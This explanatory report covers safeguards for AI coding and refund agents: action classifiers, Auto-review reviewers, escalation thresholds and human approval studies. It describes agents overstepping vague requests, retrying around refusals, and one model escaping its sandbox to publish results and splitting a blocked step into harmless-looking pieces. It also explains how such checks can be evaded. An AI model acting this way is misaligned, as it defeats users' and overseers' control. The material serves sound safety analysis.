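Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At these rates, the full classifier stops 83 dangerous actions, misses 17 and blocks about 400 harmless ones. About one block in six is correct, even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. The share of correct blocks falls as dangerous actions become rarer, as the next table shows.

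| Dangerous actions in 100,000 | Stopped | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

Out of 100 dangerous actions, the first stage alone would stop 93, but it would also block about 8,500 harmless actions. Adding the second stage avoids about 8,100 of these false alarms but lets through about ten more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 false alarms avoided. This is worthwhile if a dangerous action does less than 780 times as much harm as a false alarm, which may be true of losing an unimportant branch but not of losing a customer database. A builder can therefore let the first stage alone decide on a few catastrophic actions and use both stages for everything else.

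### Why a refusal should not end the run

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after it. Suppose an agent takes 200 harmless actions, and the classifier wrongly blocks each with an independent probability of 0.4%. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. If every block ended the run, more than half of these runs would fail because of a false alarm.

Auto mode instead returns the refusal as the result of the tool call, so a false alarm usually adds one step. The reason for the refusal helps the agent choose that step. An agent told only that the software blocked the deletion may repeat the command or give up, but if it's told that the user never mentioned the shared server, it can delete the local branches and leave the ones on the server alone.

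This also gives an agent that is trying to take a dangerous action more chances to get it past the classifier. With a 17% miss rate, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time if the classifier's errors were independent. They probably aren't, but the risk still grows with each attempt, as it does with retries against an imperfect verifier. Auto mode tells the agent not to work around a refusal. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

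The limit of 20 works only because false alarms are rare. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach it after about 235 actions on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

### Vague requests mistaken for permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The user never mentioned overwriting history. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

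The test results fit this explanation. About three-fifths of the misses come from the second stage, where the classifier reasons about whether the user's words authorize the action. This reasoning removes most false alarms, but it can also lead the classifier to conclude that the user gave permission when they didn't.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately vague requests. Each made the user's aim clear but left open which systems to change, how many of them, or how much risk to take. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

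Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. When the usual command for a cleanup task was unavailable, agents edited the files that record the system's state instead, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions on these tasks. Version control can restore an edited file, but it can't undo what another program has done after reading it. Letting edits skip the classifier is therefore safe only if nothing acts on the file before somebody reviews it.

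The classifier did only somewhat better on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so a block didn't indicate whether the user had authorised the action. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their unusual requests and don't regard the two results as contradictory. Still, their requests concentrate on the weakness that Anthropic found in its own misses, and Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. If the user never decided which branches to delete, the transcript doesn't contain the answer, so the agent has to ask the user.

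### Commands whose text does not show their effects

A classifier can also fail when the request is clear. Programmers often use the command "make clean" to remove temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that it can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

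The proposed alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container with no network connection. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted, then gives a model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks to compare the two approaches. In each, the user asked the agent to run a tool that would secretly delete or overwrite a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. They ran Claude Code once with auto mode and once with Caper in place of auto mode's classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. Caper also blocked fewer of the harmless versions, 2.0% compared with 3.9%. On a broader set of 682 programming tasks, the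 harm rates were closer, at 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper.

Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to judge the actions and a model from another developer as the agent, so the experiment compares two designs and doesn't measure Anthropic's commercial product. The 102 tasks were also built around the kind of harm that Caper detects best. The comparison with the harmless twins still shows that greater strictness can't replace missing information. In Wu and colleagues' own software, the same judging model without the report reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the report, it reduced harm to 7.8% and blocked 1.0% of the twins.

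Caper adds about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. The method works only if the software can undo a command's effects. The refund agent can't try out a real payment, but its builder could use a payment service's test mode or have the guardrail compute the resulting account balance in advance.

### Reviewers in Cursor and Codex

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, both have a feature called Auto-review that is similar to auto mode. The main difference is how much the reviewing model can read.

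In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe Cursor's reviewer as a small model that can open and search the project's files, so it can read a script before allowing the agent to run it. This addresses part of the problem that Wu and colleagues describe, but reading a program doesn't always reveal what it will do, and compiled programs are hard to read.

Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of its developers' work, along with synthetic dangerous ones. Its engineers also ran the same cases repeatedly, because the reviewer is a language model and its verdicts can vary, as an agent's actions do. If the reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four, they usually concluded that its instructions were unclear and revised them. A builder who tests each dangerous action only once would miss this variation and might count an action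 as caught when the reviewer usually allows it.

OpenAI's reviewer is a separate agent that checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

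According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool call results, both of which Anthropic removes. This gives the reviewer more context but also exposes it more to the agent's arguments and to planted instructions. If too many routine actions need review, the documentation advises users to improve the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

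| | Claude Code auto mode (March 2026) | Cursor Auto-review | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only tools, specifically allowed commands, edits inside the project | Actions covered by allow rules or the sandbox | Anything permitted inside the sandbox |
| What the reviewer can read | User's messages and tool calls | The action in context and the project's files | User's and agent's messages, tool calls and their results |
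| Reported blocks | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 4% of reviewed actions | About 1% of reviewed actions |
| Dangerous actions caught | 83% of 52 real ones | No figure | 90.3% of synthetic overeager ones |
| Refusals before the agent must stop | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | No figure | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

These figures can't be used to rank the products. Cursor's 4% includes correct blocks, while Anthropic's 0.4% counts only false alarms. Codex's 1% covers only the actions that reach the reviewer, and would be 0.07% as a share of all actions. The catch rates come from different tests, and synthetic dangerous actions may be easier to recognise than real ones.

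Interruptions are closer to what users notice. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of conversations using Auto-review contain at least one interruption. Cursor's agent can often avoid one by choosing a safer action after a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex recovers this way after more than half of refusals.

### Changes to auto mode since March

Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, partly because it had stopped more dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several changes to the classifier, including a new category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that it should refuse even if the user asks for them. The classifier therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user consented to the actions where a mistake would do the most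 harm.

The software also gives the classifier facts about the project. It lists the changed files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before an upload. These facts fill some of the gaps left by removing tool results, and the agent can't distort them because they come from the software.

In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic cautions that this isn't the miss rate for ordinary work, so it can't be compared with the 17% from March.

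Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. Without these safeguards, the rates were 0.09% for recent Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude result is therefore weak evidence about auto mode's effect, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. Codex's reviewer prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the Claude results but wanted more independent confirmation.

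### Harm spread over several steps

The refund agent might grant a customer $84 in store credit for the broken blender and, ten messages later, refund $84 to her card for the same blender. Each action is within the limits and matches a valid order, so a guardrail that compares each call only with the order's price would allow both. The builder can prevent this error with a rule that adds up all credits and refunds for an item, but only if they think of the combination in advance.

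Auto mode's classifier offers some protection against this because it receives the earlier tool calls as well as the current one. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier should judge what the program does. But it still judges only one action at a time, and it doesn't review edits inside the project when the agent makes them. Codex's reviewer doesn't review anything inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful change could also get past Caper in pieces that each look harmless, which they didn't test.

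The problem grows with the length of the run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one test, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark told participants to submit results on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them there. Earlier models had given up at that point. On another occasion, a check blocked the model, and it got around the check by taking steps that could each look acceptable.

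OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions so far for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the work should continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and in July reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

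This is weaker evidence than the tests of auto mode. OpenAI gives no catch rate or false alarm rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One of the low-severity misses was a command to kill every process that the agent had permission to stop on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. OpenAI also changed the model and the monitor together, so it's hard to tell how much monitoring contributed to the later good behaviour.

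A false alarm from such a monitor is more disruptive than one from a classifier that returns its refusals to the agent, because a person has to respond to each pause. Suppose the 100,000 actions in the earlier example came from 1,000 runs. A monitor that wrongly paused 2% of the runs would interrupt people 20 times. Most of the classifier's 400 false blocks would only add one step each to the agent's work.

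A monitor may also need to see several steps before it recognises a pattern, and some of those steps will already have taken effect. In the blender example, it could notice the duplicate when the agent requests the card payment, while the shop can still cancel the store credit. If the agent had sent the card payment first, the money would already be gone. So the shop needs to check every card payment before it goes out, even if a monitor follows the whole conversation.

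## When the agent should stop and ask

A guardrail can block an action, but it can't supply a missing fact or make a decision that belongs to someone else. In those cases the agent has to ask the user or escalate the task to an employee. An agent that asked about everything would save people little time, so the builder needs a rule for which tasks to escalate.

In one common rule, the agent or a separate call to the same model estimates the chance that the work is correct, and the software sends the task to a person if the estimate is below a threshold. The refund agent might pay at 95% and hand the request to an employee at 70%.

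### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches the agent's success rate, so that the agent completes 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Confidence discriminates if it is lower on the tasks the agent fails than on those it completes.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts *N* tasks into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin, the tester takes the gap between the share of tasks that succeeded, *a*, and the average confidence, *c*, then weights the gap by the number of tasks in the bin, *n*:

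ECE = (*n*₁/*N*) × |*a*₁ − *c*₁| + (*n*₂/*N*) × |*a*₂ − *c*₂| + …

Perfect calibration gives 0. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(success higher) + ½ × P(tie).

A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives half credit for ties. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues omits this half credit, so an agent that gave every task the same score would get 0 instead of 0.5.

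Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level, so nobody can use its scores to decide which tasks to review. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any constant score that equals the success rate.

Another agent might state 99% on every success and 98% on every failure. It is far too confident, so its ECE is about 0.19. But its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 98.5% would catch every failure. A builder can correct its calibration by replacing each stated number with the success rate observed at that number, but this correction doesn't help the agent that always states 80%.

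### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an agent fails 200 of 1,000 tasks, and an employee reviews 300 of the tasks and corrects every failure among them. If the employee picks the 300 at random, they will contain about 60 failures. About 140 failures then remain among the 700 unreviewed tasks, an error rate of 20%. If the employee instead reviews the 300 tasks the agent is least confident about, and these contain 150 failures, only 50 remain among the other 700, an error rate of 7.1%.

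To plot this trade-off for every threshold, the builder has employees label a sample of finished tasks, then sorts the tasks by confidence score, lowest first. For each position in the list, the builder plots the share of tasks up to that point against the error rate among the rest. A flat line means the scores are useless for choosing tasks. The table gives points on one imaginary curve, with costs based on $5 per review and $84 per wrong refund.

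| Tasks reviewed | Failures found | Error rate in the rest | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | $16,800 |
| 100 | 70 | 14.4% | $11,420 |
| 300 | 150 | 7.1% | $5,700 |
| 500 | 180 | 4.0% | $4,180 |
| 700 | 190 | 3.3% | $4,340 |
| 1,000 | 200 | – | $5,000 |

Reviewing more tasks is worthwhile as long as more than 5/84 (about 6%) of them are failures. Of the tasks between positions 300 and 500, 15% are failures, so the shop should review them. The share falls to 5% between 500 and 700, so the shop should stop at 500. If a wrong refund cost only $20, the break-even share would be 25%, and 300 reviews would be the cheapest option in the table.

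If the agent's confidence scores are calibrated, the shop can calculate the review threshold directly. It should review a refund when the chance of failure times $84 exceeds $5, which means any refund with confidence below 94%. With uncalibrated scores, the same threshold could send nearly every refund to employees, or almost none, so the builder has to use the curve instead.

The imaginary scores in the table have an AUROC of about 0.84. If the AUROC were 0.62, and the scores for successes and failures followed bell curves of equal width, the 300 tasks with the lowest confidence scores would contain only about 85 of the 200 failures. The error rate among the remaining tasks would be 16%, not much better than with random review.

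### How well agents predict their own failures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton asked each model to assess itself with a score from 0 to 100 at the end of every run. They gave the model the full record of the run and told it to consider errors, unfinished steps and anything ambiguous. They used self-assessment because commercial services don't let customers inspect a model's internal state. Self-assessment may be less accurate, though. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), a method that uses the model's internal representations had the best AUROC in all nine combinations of model and test environment.

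Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and declined in some of the newest models. Agents on GAIA therefore got better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at identifying which answers were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failures are easier to predict on τ-bench because the agent has fewer possible actions and the simulated customer's reactions give it clues.

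Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but from a low level. For most models, setting aside the least confident runs worked no better than setting aside random ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. All the agents were overconfident on τ-bench. On GAIA, discrimination had not improved, but most models could still identify some of their failures. A shop that plans to rely on its agent's confidence therefore needs to test that confidence on the shop's own requests.

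A score is also less useful if it comes after the run, because the agent may have already paid the refund. It can still help when the agent only drafts refunds and other software pays them.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of an agent's chance of success made before, during and after its work. Three models attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and a separate instance of the same model made the estimates. Before the work, the estimating instance could read the project but not run or change anything. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch.

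| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The earlier estimates discriminated slightly better for all three models, although the reviewer had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. With 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval for even the 0.64 includes 0.5. Still, on this evidence, an estimate made before the run is no worse than a later one, and it comes before the agent has done anything irreversible.

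Claude's estimates of its chance of success, made during the work, were a poor basis for deciding when to stop. The average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, and it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. Escalating whenever the estimate dropped below 50% would have interrupted most of the successful runs, after the agent had done most of the work.

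Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence but more than doubled the cost per task, from $0.23 to $0.52. It also raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, though this could again be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the scores of good and bad patches about equally. Adjusting that model's ordinary scores to match past results reduced its ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when it was told to look for bugs, but such an adjustment leaves the scores just as weak at ranking good patches above bad ones.

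A good AUROC may reflect only that some tasks are harder than others. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also compares successful and failed runs of the same task, which removes the effect of task difficulty. Agent A from the first section always fails the same tasks, so its builder only needs a score that identifies hard tasks. Agent B can fail any task, so its builder needs a score that distinguishes bad runs from good runs of the same task.

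### Triggers that do not depend on stated confidence

Alternatively, the shop can run the agent twice on copies of its data and escalate the request to an employee if the proposed refunds differ. Agent B, which succeeds 60% of the time, gets both runs right in 36% of cases and both wrong in 16%. If its wrong runs always match each other, 31% of the results that pass the check are wrong, compared with 40% without it. If they never match, every result that passes is right, but 64% of requests go to an employee. Agent A's runs always agree, so the check catches none of its failures.

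Yagubyan found that runs were correct more often where a model chose its tools consistently, and his figures give a rough idea of the benefit of escalating the other cases. Escalating the least consistent 45% or so would have cut the error rate in the cases left to the agent from 22.9% to 9.8%. But he measured consistency by running each task ten times, which would be expensive for every customer request, and he chose the cutoff using the same 19 tasks.

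When an agent is missing information, what is missing determines whether it should ask and whom. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. The refund agent can look up the delivery date itself, but it has to ask the customer whether she wants a refund or a replacement, and it has to ask an employee for an exception to the policy because only an employee can grant one.

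An agent should stop for review before any irreversible action or any expense over a set limit, however confident it is. Anthropic's example is an instruction to flag any expense over $100. The software that runs the agent should enforce the limit, because an agent trained to ask may not do so. OpenAI's Operator, for example, bought eggs without the user's confirmation.

### Do agents ask at the right moment?

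Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps an agent at different points in a run. They removed a piece of information from each task, such as the goal or the source of the input data, prevented the agent from asking for it, and supplied it partway through. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded on SWE-Bench Pro and on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use.

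| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal recovered nearly all the lost success, and an answer halfway through recovered almost none. Late answers helped considerably on SWE-Bench Pro, so Gulati and colleagues' results contradict the general claim in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. Each result rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little. The safest conclusion is that an agent should confirm the goal before it starts, but should still ask if it finds a gap later.

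In a separate experiment, three models could ask questions during 100 sessions each. The sessions covered seven office tasks from a benchmark called TheAgentCompany, all with something missing from the instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. The timing of an answer about the goal made no reliable difference on this benchmark, so Gulati and colleagues go too far, at least here, in concluding that no model asked at the best time for any kind of information.

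Gulati and colleagues also call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, but every task lacked some information, so a rate of 52% doesn't establish that it asked too much. A better test would compare an agent's catch rate (how often it asks when something essential is missing) with its false alarm rate (how often it asks when nothing is). *LHAW* (2026), the collection they took their tasks from, has criteria for false alarms. It marks a question as unnecessary if the instructions already contain the answer, and as redundant if the agent has asked it before.

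Data from Claude Code cover far more sessions but don't show whether the agent's questions were good. Anthropic, which trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often on the complex ones. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software vendor Cosmic. A figure caption reproduced by MarketNews says the comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions.

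Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, another vendor's summary of the research, reports that 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Of the users' interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context. Claude probably should have asked for it in at least some of those cases.

### A combined rule for refunds

The shop can combine these triggers. Before any money moves, the agent works on a draft and the software applies the following rule.

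1. If the request belongs to a category that the agent regularly fails, such as orders paid for with two cards, it goes to an employee at once.
2. If a required fact is missing, the agent checks the records and then asks the customer. If the fact is still missing after one question, or the policy doesn't cover the case, an employee decides.
3. If the refund exceeds $100, or would take the customer's total for the month above a set limit, an employee approves it.
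4. If a second run on a copy of the data proposes a different refund, an employee chooses.
5. If the confidence score is below the threshold for that action, an employee reviews the draft.

The threshold in the last step should depend on how much a mistake costs. If a review costs $5 and the shop can reverse mistaken store credit for $10, the agent can skip the review when its calibrated confidence is at least 50%. For an $84 card payment, the threshold rises to 94%.

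Every trigger adds false alarms. If four triggers each stopped 5% of correct refunds independently, together they would stop 18.5%. With 800 correct refunds a week, that is 148 unnecessary reviews, which would cost about $740. The builder should record which triggers caught each error and remove any trigger that catches only errors the others also catch.

Some errors get past all five steps. If the agent misreads the policy the same way every time, both runs will agree and its confidence may be high. Employees who see only escalated requests will never find this error, so the shop also needs to review a small random sample of the refunds that passed. The shop can use the labels from that sample to redraw the threshold curve.

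The shop will need to redraw the curve whenever it changes the model. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success before starting each task, and those estimates averaged 99%. A 94% threshold would therefore have escalated very few tasks, even though the model failed 78% of the tasks it was given. At the same threshold, a model that gives lower estimates could escalate so many requests that employees fall behind. The rule also can't detect when a customer gives the agent a false answer, and it can prevent a wrong refund only if the employee reviewing the request decides correctly.

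## What human reviewers catch and miss

The calculations so far assume that an employee who reviews a refund always decides it correctly. In experiments, people reviewing agents' work caught between about one error in seven and two in three, depending on what they saw and how much of it there was.

### What a reviewer sees and can still prevent

A person can review an agent's work at four points.

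| Type of review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Everything, if the agent keeps to the plan |
| Each action | One tool call, while the run is paused | That call and everything after it |
| Live supervision | The agent's calls as they happen | Only what comes after the interruption |
| Finished result | The final draft or the completed work | Everything in a draft, but no payment already made |

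For the broken blender, the plan might be to look up order A173, check that it qualifies, and refund the card. An employee could object that the customer asked for a replacement. The employee couldn't catch a wrong refund amount, because the agent hasn't looked up the price yet.

A prompt for the refund call shows the order number and the $84. Unless the software adds the order record, the employee can't tell from the prompt whether the blender has arrived or whether the shop has already refunded it.

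A supervisor watching live sees the eligibility check perhaps only two seconds before the payment. Live supervision therefore suits slow work with reversible steps. It fails when the supervisor looks away, as Geoffrey Fowler did before OpenAI's Operator bought his eggs. An employee reviewing a finished draft has the most information because the whole record is available, and no money has moved yet.

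### One dangerous command among many prompts

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it published the largest experiment on approving single actions. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study in Claude Code, where they approved or refused the agent's commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided.

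The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

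| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too. Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier flagged it would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

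Human review adds very little here for the time it takes. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, then at these rates a person who reviewed everything the classifier allowed would catch one more dangerous command for roughly every 175,000 prompts.

The testers in the experiment worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A programmer might be more careful with a real database. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

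The setup also removed a person's main advantage over the classifier. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" knows which branches they meant, and auto mode often fails when the request doesn't make this clear. The testers had no such knowledge, and the commands were dangerous whatever anyone had intended. The result is therefore weak evidence about vague requests, where a user may do better than the classifier.

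The drop from 17% to 5% is between different groups of testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could arise because testers who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth one sooner.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. It gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate in the March tests makes it unlikely that the classifier scored well simply by blocking too many commands. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment needs independent replication before a builder treats either number as typical.

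### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity Anthropic tested.

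These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, ten of them with serious harm, and the system could flag all ten. If it also flagged 150 harmless manual sessions and 390 harmless auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%, although the two modes would be equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the classifier's refusals made the safety system more likely to flag a session.

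Users also choose their mode, and someone about to change a live database may switch to manual approval because the work is risky. Accounts that share their data may also differ from those that don't. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

### Why a high approval rate can be reasonable

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

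The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, a reviewer who stops every dangerous command and refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones approves 97% of prompts, the same share as one who stops no dangerous commands and refuses 3% of the harmless ones. The evidence for inattention comes from the experiment, where the right answer was known and testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

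Users' settings are more revealing than how often they click "approve". By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 62% had either used the mode that turns approval off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval turned off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users hadn't already turned off.

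*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files, which is the same problem a classifier has with "make clean".

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, 13 times the rate for single commands. Plans are written in ordinary language and involve choices users have opinions about. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet. The high rate suggests that users read plans and respond to them. It doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, since users may reject a sound plan because they changed their minds, or approve a bad one because it sounds sensible.

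### From approving each step to watching the run

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). Interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving actions one at a time to stepping in when something goes wrong.

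This reading is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people who stop approving actions manually have stopped paying attention. But other things change with experience too, and people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, also cautions that manual approval was the default, so part of the increase may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

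Longer steps also give users more time to interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. If experienced users assign longer tasks, they could interrupt more steps without watching more closely.

The study also doesn't measure whether users interrupted in time. A programmer who stops an agent halfway through editing a file has lost very little, but an employee who stops the refund agent just after it has paid the wrong customer is too late to prevent that mistake and can only prevent later ones.

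### Checking finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people on finished code. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had an error that the tests missed. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

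They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with usable results (39%). In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The researchers traced where each of the 43 failures began.

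| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't fix it | 4 |

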